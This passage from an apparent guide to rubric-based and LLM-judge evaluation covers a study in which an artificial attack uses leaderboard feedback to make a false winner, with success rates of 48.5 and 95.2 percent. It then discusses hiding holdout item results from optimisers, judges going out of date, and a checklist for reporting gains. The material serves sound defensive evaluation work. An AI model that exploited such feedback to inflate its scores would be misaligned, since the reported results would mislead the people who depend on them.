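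Allouah and Duchi used an artificial attack on four benchmarks to show how feedback can produce a false winner. The attack submitted thousands of random combinations of two models, then built a final system from the combinations that the feedback had favoured. When the benchmark released an overall score only if it set a record, the final system falsely took first place in 48.5 percent of trials on average. The rate was 95.2 percent when the benchmark released task-by-task scores for every submission unless an earlier one had matched or beaten it on all tasks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development would produce a false winner.

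The item-by-item results of a held-out rubric evaluation should be kept out of the loop. These results make feedback useful to an optimiser, so revealing them is also the fastest way to overfit to the holdout. The evaluator can release a single total at a few planned points, and only when the improvement exceeds a set margin. If the team needs the detailed results to fix a fault, those items join the development set and the evaluator writes new ones. *TDAD* does this in production, where hidden tests that an agent fails become visible.

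Judges also become outdated even when they are not reused. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on older models' answers struggled to evaluate answers from newer, stronger models, and that retraining on newer answers helped considerably. This is another reason to collect new human ratings in every round, as Dietz recommends.

### Reporting checklist

A report of a measured gain should include:

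- the claim, and whether the rubric is itself the requirement
- everything the generator and the evaluator shared, including prompts, models and conversation history
- the number of questions, drafts and revision rounds, and the number of versions the team tried and discarded
- the mean scores before and after, and the standard deviation of the baseline scores, under every measure and for the same saved outputs
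- the gain under each measure and each part of the inflation, with 95 percent intervals from paired differences
- the gain from revision without the rubric, using the same amount of computation
- the average length of the outputs before and after
- the name, version and full instructions of each judge
- for comparisons, the order of presentation and how often the first and second outputs won
- who wrote the independent rubric, and what they had seen of the first one
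- the number and expertise of the human raters, whether they had the rubric, and how well they agreed
- how often the team had already used each holdout, and what feedback it received
- any faults that someone found by reading a sample of the outputs in full
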